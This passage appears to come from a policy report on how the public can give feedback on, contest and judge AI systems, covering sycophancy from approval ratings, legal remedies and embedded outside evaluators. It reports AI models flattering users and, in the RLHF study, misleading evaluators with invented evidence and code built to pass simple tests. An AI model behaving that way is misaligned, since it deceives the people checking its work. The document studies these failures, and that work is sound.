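This protects the company from misreading its users, but the goal was still to get people to chat more. The most successful versions increased use by up to 19.4%. Some of those people were presumably having more fun and others may have been lonely, but the measure can't distinguish between them.

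After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure this. Return visits would be easy to count, but training for them could bring back the problem OpenAI was trying to fix, because participants in the experiment on personal conflicts were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot.

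It would be better to ask people a week or a month later whether the advice helped. The Claude ratings partly support this, since they fell once people had acted on certain kinds of advice. But a later survey would miss people who still believed something false the chatbot had told them, and they may be the ones it harmed most. Companies don't seem to have published a trial of delayed ratings, so it isn't clear how many users would reply or how much their answers would change a model.

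### People with no button to press

Users who give ratings are an unusual sample of all users. Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict ratings well from the type of conversation alone. Anthropic warns that people who rate Claude may differ from its other users and probably choose unusually good or bad conversations to rate.

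A company can partly correct for gaps in its ratings by giving more weight to ratings from groups that rarely send them and to ratings of uses that are rarely rated, but weighting can't add the views of people who never use the system.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his girlfriend is manipulative, it says yes, and he presses thumbs up. She can't reply, and she may never learn about the conversation. If the chatbot was Claude, his rating also sent Anthropic the full conversation, including whatever he had said about her. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Training on users' approval can therefore make a model less fair to the people users talk about.

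The hiring tool has the same problem. A recruiter can rate a shortlist as soon as it appears, months before she knows whether anyone on it is good at the job. If she gives high ratings to shortlists of familiar-looking candidates, the developer may train the tool to produce more like them.

Letting applicants rate the tool as well wouldn't help much. Most rejected applicants would give it a thumbs down whether or not it had treated them fairly, so the developer couldn't tell from the ratings when the tool had made a mistake, such as misreading someone's degree.

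## Fault reports, complaints and legal rights

Unlike a rating, a complaint describes a particular mistake and asks someone to correct it. Suppose the hiring tool misreads an applicant's Kenyan master's degree as a school certificate and ranks her 212th out of 300. To get a remedy, she has to find out that software ranked her, gather evidence of the mistake, work out which organisation is responsible and get an answer from it.

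### Where complaints get lost

Many applicants never suspect that software played a part in their rejection, because the rejection email rarely mentions it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know that an AI system is affecting them.

Even an applicant who suspects that a hiring tool marked her down unfairly has little evidence. She has her own CV, but the employer has the ranking and the software company has the code. To show that the tool marks down all African degrees, she would also need other applicants' results, which the employer will probably refuse to share because they contain personal data.

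She then has to decide whom to complain to. The employer may blame the software company, but the company's contract may make the employer responsible. The committee criticised developers' freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. Going to a regulator isn't simple either, because at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

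If the employer replies, it may say that a recruiter made the decision. That can be technically true even if the recruiter opened only the top 20 applications. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights rejects this defence, arguing that merely having a person in the process doesn't amount to meaningful human involvement.

By the time she wins the argument, somebody else probably has the job. The employer can correct her record, but the tool will keep misreading Kenyan degrees until the software company fixes it.

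Even moderate losses at each step mean that very few people obtain a remedy. If half of those remaining got past each of the five steps, only about 31 of every 1,000 people with a valid complaint would obtain one (1,000 × 0.5⁵). An employer that has settled 31 complaints may therefore have misjudged far more than 31 people. *Rights vulnerability* (2026), a paper from the UK digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that the burden of identifying and challenging harmful AI shouldn't fall on individuals.

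### Users who investigate together

People can collect much better evidence as a group than alone. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software cropping photos for previews seemed to favour white faces. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, swapped the positions, and compared the previews. Twitter had tested the software for bias before launch and found none. After the complaints, it ran larger tests and found that the software favoured white people over Black people by four percentage points and women over men by eight. In 2021 it began showing ordinary photos uncropped in its mobile apps.

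*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) names this kind of investigation and argues that users can expose harmful behaviour that formal audits miss, whether or not they know how the software works. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that expert auditors may not think to test for some failures because they appear only when people use a system in a particular setting, or look harmful only to someone who knows that setting.

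Participants in these audits do different jobs. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from four cases in which some users proposed an explanation, some collected examples, and others publicised the problem, reported it to the company or the press, or supplied background. Someone without technical skills can therefore help by contributing a single screenshot.

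Any Twitter user could upload a picture and see the result within seconds, but job applicants can't test a hiring tool this way. They could send an employer pairs of CVs that differ only in where the degree came from, but they would see only which applications led to an interview, and the employer might treat invented applications as fraud. User audits work best on systems that anyone can try, so they are least available to people whom a deployer ranks or scores with a system they can't access.

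Companies can also organise user audits themselves. The study of industry practice found that staff had trouble recruiting suitable people and turning those people's reports into something engineers could act on. A company that runs its own audit decides whether to share the results outside the company.

### Protecting people who report flaws

Outsiders who test an AI system may break its terms of service. The company could close their accounts or sue them, so they have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Security researchers faced the same problem with software, and many companies now promise not to take action against people who look for security holes in good faith, report them privately and allow time for a fix.

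Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose extending this practice to general-purpose AI. Their plan has several parts:

- **A standard report.** The reporter states which version of the system failed, what happened, how to reproduce it and which policy the behaviour violates.
- **Protection for reporters.** Developers promise not to punish people who follow published rules for testing, and accept reports about a wide range of harms as well as security holes.
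- **A coordination centre.** A shared body passes each report to everyone who needs it. This matters because a flaw in one company's model often turns up in its competitors' models too.

These reports would be stronger if the developer published a specification, because users could then show that a chatbot had broken the company's own written rules.

The comparison with security has limits, because engineers usually agree that a flaw that leaks passwords needs fixing, but they may not agree that a model gives too little weight to career breaks. The plan also helps people who can run tests much more than it helps someone with a single rejection email. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many outside reports of AI flaws lead to a fix, so it is hard to say how much better a reporting programme works than a feedback form alone. A developer could easily fill that gap by publishing how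 many reports it received, how many it confirmed and how many led to a fix.

### Incident databases

An incident database keeps a public record of failures so developers and deployers can learn from other people's mistakes. The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, relies heavily on press coverage and groups news reports about the same event into one numbered entry. An employer that wanted to score its staff with an algorithm could look up how similar systems went wrong.

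The AI Incident Database's entry 96, *Houston Schools Must Face Teacher Evaluation Lawsuit*, covers a dispute over software that scored teachers. It records who supplied the software, who used it and what the teachers objected to. It wrongly attributes the court's view to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, when a magistrate judge in a lower federal court wrote the opinion. A mistake like this matters little to a developer looking for warnings, but it could embarrass a claimant who relied on the entry in court.

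A database compiled from news also misses failures that journalists never hear about. Companies don't have to respond to its entries, and people who were harmed have to get any remedy elsewhere, as the Houston teachers did by going to court.

### The Houston teachers

From the 2011–12 to the 2015–16 school year, Houston's school district based a large part of its teacher evaluations on "value-added" scores and could dismiss teachers over them, Education Week (2017) reported. Software from the SAS Institute estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' progress in tests. The district aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. Ravitch (2017), a firm opponent of this kind of scoring, writes in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* that the district dismissed 221 teachers in a single year because of their scores.

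SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or even to the district. A teacher with a low score could not tell whether it reflected her teaching or a mistake in the data. In 2014 the teachers' union sued on behalf of nine teachers.

The union mainly argued that secret scores denied teachers due process, which didn't require proof that any score was wrong. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking away someone's property without due process, and the courts count a teacher's protected job as property. Under earlier rulings, a district that wants to dismiss such a teacher must give its reasons in enough detail for her to show an error. The teachers argued that a secret score made it impossible to do so.

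The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a conflict between companies' understandable secrecy and the teachers' constitutional rights. The school district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they received, and it didn't check the scores itself.

The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's score after finding a mistake, because doing so could change everyone else's. Suppose, for example, that three classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of 6. The scores are −2, 0 and +2. If the first class actually improved by 7 points, the average rises to 7 and the scores become 0, −1 and +1, so correcting one teacher's record lowers the other two teachers' scores. The judge, Stephen Smith, was troubled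 that the district put cost ahead of accuracy, and more troubled that one wrong score could affect every teacher in the city.

On 4 May 2017, Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim about secrecy, so the teachers could take it to trial. He ruled for the district on their other constitutional claims, including unequal treatment, because the Constitution lets a government use a crude measure for a rational purpose. He did not find that the scores were inaccurate or order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if the teachers won, the right remedy would be to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

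The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The settlement came after five school years of scoring, by which time some teachers had already lost their jobs.

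### The Dutch fraud-detection system

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a legal scheme that let Dutch public bodies combine their records on people and search them for signs of benefit, allowance or tax fraud. When someone's records matched a risk model, the system produced a risk report, and officials could investigate. The law did not require them to tell the person that the report existed.

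Five organisations and two individuals sued the Dutch state (The Hague District Court, *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)*, 2020). The organisations included a lawyers' human rights committee, privacy groups and a national council representing benefit recipients. The claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only when necessary and proportionate.

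The claimants couldn't say exactly how SyRI worked because the state wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The state didn't give the judges information they could check either, so the court could not tell which side was right about how sophisticated the software was.

The state's secrecy then counted against it, because a government that interferes with private life has to justify the interference. The court found that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (quoted in translation in Bouter, 2020). According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, the judges also held that a risk report significantly affected the person named in it, whether or not the state intended it to.

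The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It declared the SyRI provisions non-binding (Dommering 2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*). The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and did not forbid the government to look for it with linked data. They did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Under the judgment, parliament could still pass a better law for the same purpose. The government decided not to appeal, but Bouter considered the victory a sham in practice.

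In both cases, the claimants argued partly that they could not inspect the system, and neither court needed to determine how accurate it was. This is an encouraging precedent for anyone facing a secret score from a public body. It helps an applicant at a private company much less, because the US due process clause restrains governments and Article 8 mainly limits the state. The claimants also had the support of organisations, such as the Houston union with its more than 6,100 members, while a rejected applicant usually has nobody to share the cost of a lawyer.

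### What the EU AI Act promises, and when

The EU's AI Act gives affected people several rights that don't depend on a constitutional case. Many of them concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants, deciding benefit claims and scoring people's credit. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed much of this. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, cites missing technical standards as one reason.

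| Provision | What it offers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory forum (Article 67) | Outside groups advise the EU bodies that oversee the Act | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Complaints (Article 85) | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanations (Article 86) | A person can ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision | Not postponed by name, but depends on rules that start on 2 December 2027 |
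| Notice to people (Article 26(11)) | Deployers tell people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to workers (Article 26(7)) | Employers tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | From 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers assess who might suffer harm before they use a system | From 2 December 2027 |

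The dates for high-risk systems come from the amended Article 113, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The amendment postpones Articles 6 to 27, which make up the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The dates in the table are for uses such as hiring and benefits. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

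Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, so the amendment doesn't postpone them directly. But Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for decisions based on a high-risk system, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't yet apply to hiring tools. If an applicant asked for an explanation today, she could point out that her right is in force, and the employer could reply that its software doesn't yet count as high-risk. A court may have to settle this, though the employer seems to have the better argument.

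An applicant needs to know about the software before she can ask for an explanation, and the amendment delayed the duty to tell her, among others. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), a record of policy changes, lists that duty as having a grace period.

Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and, if nobody redesigned it, might never owe applicants notice or an explanation under the Act. This exemption has no end date for private companies, which makes it a much bigger gap than the 16-month delay. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

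### Using the rights that already apply

A job applicant can already complain under Article 85, but she must point to a rule that someone has broken. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so she has a good complaint if a video interview tool scored her enthusiasm from her face. The duties on accuracy and data quality, which would help her if the tool misread her degree, don't yet apply.

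Sending a complaint to the right place may be difficult. National authorities handle most cases, but the European Union's AI Office in Brussels is solely responsible for systems in which one company built both the general-purpose model and the product on top of it, with some exceptions, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about a hiring assistant would therefore go to the AI Office if the assistant's maker also built the underlying model, but to a national authority if a start-up built the assistant on another company's model. A job applicant can't be expected to know who built the model. If the problem is how the employer used the tool, the national authority is usually responsible in both cases.

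After a complaint, the AI Office can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, inspect the company's premises, and fine it, none of which the person complaining can do. Authorities must take a complaint into account, but they don't have to give the person who sent it a decision. When a national authority refers a case to the AI Office, the office must tell it within four months whether the office will act, but the Act sets no such deadline for answering an individual. Companies under investigation also have a right to see the file, subject to confidentiality, while the amendment gives complainants no equivalent right.

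Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can seek evidence by asking the authority for documents about a system. The authority must obtain these from the developer or deployer if necessary. This could be a good way to investigate a suspicion that no single applicant can prove, such as bias against foreign degrees. However, the most useful documents may not exist until the duties on high-risk systems begin.

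Data protection law offers another route, and the amendment leaves it in place. When software makes a significant decision without real human involvement, people in the EU can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's highest court ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible answer to the Houston problem because someone independent can examine the disputed information without the code being published. The right to this explanation doesn't apply when an employer's recruiters make a real decision with the software's help.

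### Assessments and the advisory forum

Article 27 is meant to prevent harm rather than correct it. Before deployers use a high-risk system, they have to assess how they will use it, whom it could affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They send the results of this assessment to the authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to ordinary private employers, so most applicants ranked by a hiring tool would not be covered by an assessment even after December 2027.

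Deployers don't have to ask affected people for their views during an assessment. The Act's introduction only suggests involving affected people's representatives where appropriate, so a benefits office could complete the assessment without speaking to a claimant. The amendment also lets deployers refer to parts of an assessment they have already done under data protection law, and requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. These changes will save work, but deployers who can fill in most of the form from an older one are less likely to think of asking a claimant.

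The AI Act's advisory forum has members from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and universities, and EU agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. It can give opinions on how to apply the Act and publishes a yearly report. Civil society groups may speak for job applicants there, but the Act reserves no seats for affected people, and the forum doesn't deal with individual complaints. The Act also requires employers to tell workers about a system before using it, but doesn't oblige them to negotiate over it.

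### The UK report and the missing reply

The UK has no law of this kind. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year on its inquiry, received over 70 written submissions and published its report on 14 September 2026. The committee concluded that existing laws leave gaps in which people are harmed by AI and can't get redress. Regulators also lack the power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones.

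*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. Several would help at the steps where complaints fail. Organisations using AI with significant effects on people would have to disclose it and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. People could take concerns to a single regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing. Both developers and deployers would have to check for risks to human rights, which would make it harder for each to blame the other. Systems with a high risk of harming those rights would need approval before use, and the committee wants to ban software that infers emotions.

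These ideas help people notice a system and find the responsible body more than they help them gather evidence. An explanation of what a hiring tool is for wouldn't show an applicant that it misread her degree. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination, so that the organisation would have to show its system was fair. British discrimination law already shifts the burden, but only after the claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination, and an applicant who can't see anyone else's ranking may have no such facts. A full reversal would help her a great deal, but it would also expose employers to weak claims that cost money to answer, so some initial threshold, such as proof that software ranked her, would be reasonable.

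The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond to the committee's report. It had not done so by 1 December, when ten signatories from campaign groups and a university research centre wrote to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They worried that the silence reflected a wider tendency to overlook human rights in AI policy. A delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of that, particularly from a new administration. But ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, and no dedicated AI bill had followed by the time the report came out. Parliamentary committees can't force a government to adopt their recommendations, so for now the report gives applicants no new right.

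### Tools for contesting the rules themselves

People can also object to an AI law while politicians are still writing it, if they can find and understand the text. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a website built to help them do this, which holds 3,653 versions of bills, policies and national strategies. Users can search for rules about hiring software, ask questions about a bill, open the passage behind each answer and draft an amendment. They can also ask for an explanation from the viewpoint of a developer or an ordinary citizen, although the researchers warn that a model generates these viewpoints and that they don't represent real communities.

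The researchers tested the search on 360 questions for which the system first had to find the right documents. It retrieved 83.0% of the relevant passages on average, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. On another test that supplied the documents, it retrieved 99.1%. Finding the right law was therefore harder than finding the relevant passages in it, as it probably is for most members of the public.

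Twenty-four people unfamiliar with two AI bills then tried the site. When the researchers asked what they would change, most participants asked practical questions, such as what a bill covered, who would enforce it and how long companies could keep data. Those questions are useful to people drafting a law, because complaints later fail when coverage and enforcement are unclear. The study didn't test the site for drafting amendments, and it can't show whether legislators would read the results.

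Participants took the numbered citations as a sign that the answers were reliable, but rarely opened them to check, even though the exact passage was only a click away.

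## What people can judge when they cannot test a system

Unlike AI-Voyager's users, a job applicant who doubts a hiring tool has no source to open, so a consultation that asks her whether the tool works will get a guess. She can answer other questions about it well. The public can face four kinds of question about an AI system, and each takes different knowledge to answer:

| Question | In the case of the hiring tool | What a good answer takes |
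|---|---|---|
| What should the system aim at? | Should it favour long experience or promise? | Values, and some idea of the alternatives |
| What risk is acceptable? | How many good applicants may it reject by mistake? | Values, and an estimate of the risk |
| How does it affect people? | What is it like to get 40 rejections without a reason? | Experience |
| Does it work? | Do the people it ranks highly do the job better? | Test results, and the skill to interpret them |

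### Aims, risks and effects

An engineer knows more than a nurse about what software that ranks job applicants can do. But once someone has explained what each choice would involve, the nurse can judge just as well whether employers should favor experience over potential. Similarly, Anthropic asked scholars and clergy which traits an AI system should have, but didn't ask them to certify that Claude has those traits.

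Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is only partly a technical matter. Suppose a hiring tool saves an employer £200,000 a year and wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants. Specialists have to estimate both numbers, and an applicant who hasn't seen them can't say much about the risk. But specialists can't calculate whether the saving justifies the mistakes, especially since the employer keeps the money and the applicants lose the jobs. The people who bear a risk have a good claim to say how much of it they will accept.

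Affected people are often the only source of information about a system's effects. No test of hiring software would reveal that a woman stopped applying for jobs after her fortieth rejection. But her account is weak evidence of what the software did, because she may have lost out to stronger candidates every time.

Individuals can't easily judge whether a system works, because that depends on results that no individual sees. Even a regular user learns little from her own experience. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, she has a 59% chance of getting five correct answers in a row (0.9⁵), and if it is right only 80% of the time, she still has a 33% chance. She therefore can't tell from five correct answers which chatbot she has, and often she can't tell whether an answer is correct.

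### When people check a model's answers

Training on people's approval can make a model's mistakes harder to recognise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve of, as Meta did with hearts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgement of the same models before and after this training.

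In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

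| Task, and where the reward came from | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people who had judged this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, from people's general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. When the reward was based on human judgments of the reading task, readers got 58.5% of two-option questions wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

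The evaluators still made an effort after the models were trained. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote more varied tests. But the models had become better at arguing. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and drift into defending the other, and the evidence it invented was sometimes nonsense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. In programming, the model learned to write tangled code that passed the few simple tests people usually try. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistakes were easier to find.

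Nobody had told the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of answers that people approved of, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the problem was rewarding approval.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and well behind today's. The time limit also explains some of what the readers missed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which hardly anyone can read carefully in three minutes. The readers would surely have caught more with an hour. But three minutes is probably longer than most people spend checking a chatbot's answer, and a stronger model should be able to invent better evidence.

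### Giving the checkers help

People might judge better with help, and researchers have tried several kinds. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a model that was already very accurate. In the first, some participants saw opposing arguments. For the second, researchers recruited more committed participants, let them check facts anywhere on the internet, and had the model guide some of them in their research. Neither kind of help gave an overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

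Part of the difficulty is that checking a model's answers can make the results worse, even when the checker catches most of the mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right. Someone who accepts every answer scores 90. A diligent checker who overrules 20 answers corrects eight of the ten mistakes but also overturns 12 correct answers, so she scores 86. The more accurate the model, the more selective a person has to be in overruling it to improve the results.

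*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that no single expert can judge. It uses experts who can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. The AI's answer can match the ruled-out option only if it is wrong, and a wrong answer matches a third of the time. So if the AI's answers match on 5% of questions, it is wrong on about 15%.

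Affected people could contribute to a test like this. A Kenyan applicant who can't say where she belongs among 300 candidates can still say that her master's degree isn't a school certificate. But the estimate is reliable only if the assumption of randomness holds. If experts mostly rule out obviously wrong options that the AI would never choose, the AI will look more accurate than it is.

A third idea is to give the user a model of her own. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a set-up in which a second model, the warden, monitors her conversation with a model that may be trying to manipulate her. After each turn, the warden either sends her a private warning or stays silent. This could help someone who would struggle to spot manipulation herself, but she then needs a reason to trust the warden, which she can't test either.

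### The jury theorem

It is tempting to think that a large enough crowd will make up for its members' mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is true. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

probability that the majority is right = the sum, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

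C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right about 65% of the time.

| Number of judges | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
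| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A big crowd is nearly always right if its members are slightly better than chance, and nearly always wrong if they are slightly worse.

In the reading experiment, when the reward was based on people who had judged the same task, training cut the share of wrong answers that readers spotted from 59% to about 35%, taking it below the 50% line. If 101 such readers had voted independently on each wrong answer, and every wrong answer was equally convincing, the majority would have spotted about 97% of them before training and about 0.1% afterwards. Real mistakes vary in how convincing they are, so the actual drop would be smaller, but adding readers would still have made many verdicts worse.

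Independence is the other condition, and it fails whenever all the judges see the same misleading evidence. Suppose a panel assesses ten hiring tools, seven with honest brochures and three with misleading ones full of praise from employers. Each judge is right 75% of the time about the first seven but only 25% of the time about the other three. The average judge is therefore right 60% of the time (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%), as in the middle column of the table. Yet a panel of 101, or even of a million, will reach the right verdict on only about 70% of the tools, because it will be right about nearly all of the first seven and wrong about nearly all of the other three.

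Flattery may have been a shared cue of this sort in the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update. The briefing papers given to a deliberative panel are another. Reading the same papers makes the members' judgments less independent in exchange for better information, which is worthwhile only if the papers are accurate. Hearing from experts who disagree is useful partly because it stops a single document from misleading the whole panel.

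This arithmetic does not apply to questions about what a system should aim for, because they have no correct answer for the majority to find. Voting is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement about career breaks, but a poor way to measure a tool's accuracy.

### Relying on people who know more

Someone who can't test a system can still have good reasons to believe it works if somebody reliable has tested it. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of belief in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim, and might not understand them, can still have good reasons to think the expert has them. Hardwig argued that it is then rational for her to believe the claim, and that she may be less rational if she insists on working everything out herself. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none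 of whom could have done all the work in it.

The argument only works if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert knows. Houston's school district had few such reasons when it relied on secret scores for its teachers. Hardwig added in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that an expert's character matters as well as her skill, since a skilled tester may still be careless or dishonest.

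Choosing is harder when experts disagree, as they did about one of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of letting AI automate its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, responded with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few members of the public could settle this disagreement by studying the models.

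*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in such a case. One is the experts' arguments. A reader who can't check either side's premises can still notice whether Anthropic answers METR's objections or responds without addressing them. Goldman thought that an expert who keeps rebutting the other's points may well know more, but he recognised that a skilled debater can give the same impression, as the models in the reading experiment did while defending wrong answers.

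Agreement from other experts can help too, provided they judge the claim independently. Suppose each expert endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. Each independent endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true, so three of them turn even odds into 8 to 1. If the three are repeating what a colleague told them, the odds don't change. Agreement among evaluators who all work from data that Anthropic supplied falls in between, because a gap in the data could mislead them all.

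People can also rely on credentials, by which Goldman meant other experts' judgement of an expert's competence. An airline passenger who cannot fly a plane can rely on the pilot's licence. AI evaluators have no comparable credential. In September, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no standards existed yet.

Interests are easier for an outsider to assess. Anthropic sells the models, so it gains if people think they are safe. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. That is a good reason to take METR more seriously on the threshold. But METR still depends on companies for access, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that relying on good relations with them affected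 its process and which claims it left out. An interest is also only a reason why someone might be wrong, and Anthropic could be right about the threshold even though it profits from saying so.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still look up on the predicted day and see whether there is an eclipse. Claims about catastrophe can rarely be checked this way. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 95% likely if the risk is 5%, so it barely favours one estimate over the other. A developer that wanted strangers to trust its judgement could publish predictions that are easier to prove wrong, such as how many times its agents will break their restrictions in the next three months, and let an outsider record how accurate they were.

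All this requires at least two experts to compare. For many tools that employers and benefits offices buy, the seller is the only expert who has examined them closely. Even for the largest models, outsiders could see little until companies began giving evaluators access.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public their conclusions, so METR takes the role of the expert in Hardwig's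 argument.

METR's six-person team has Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" With Employee-Level Access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops it from choosing somebody else next year.

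OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed.
- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them.
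- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

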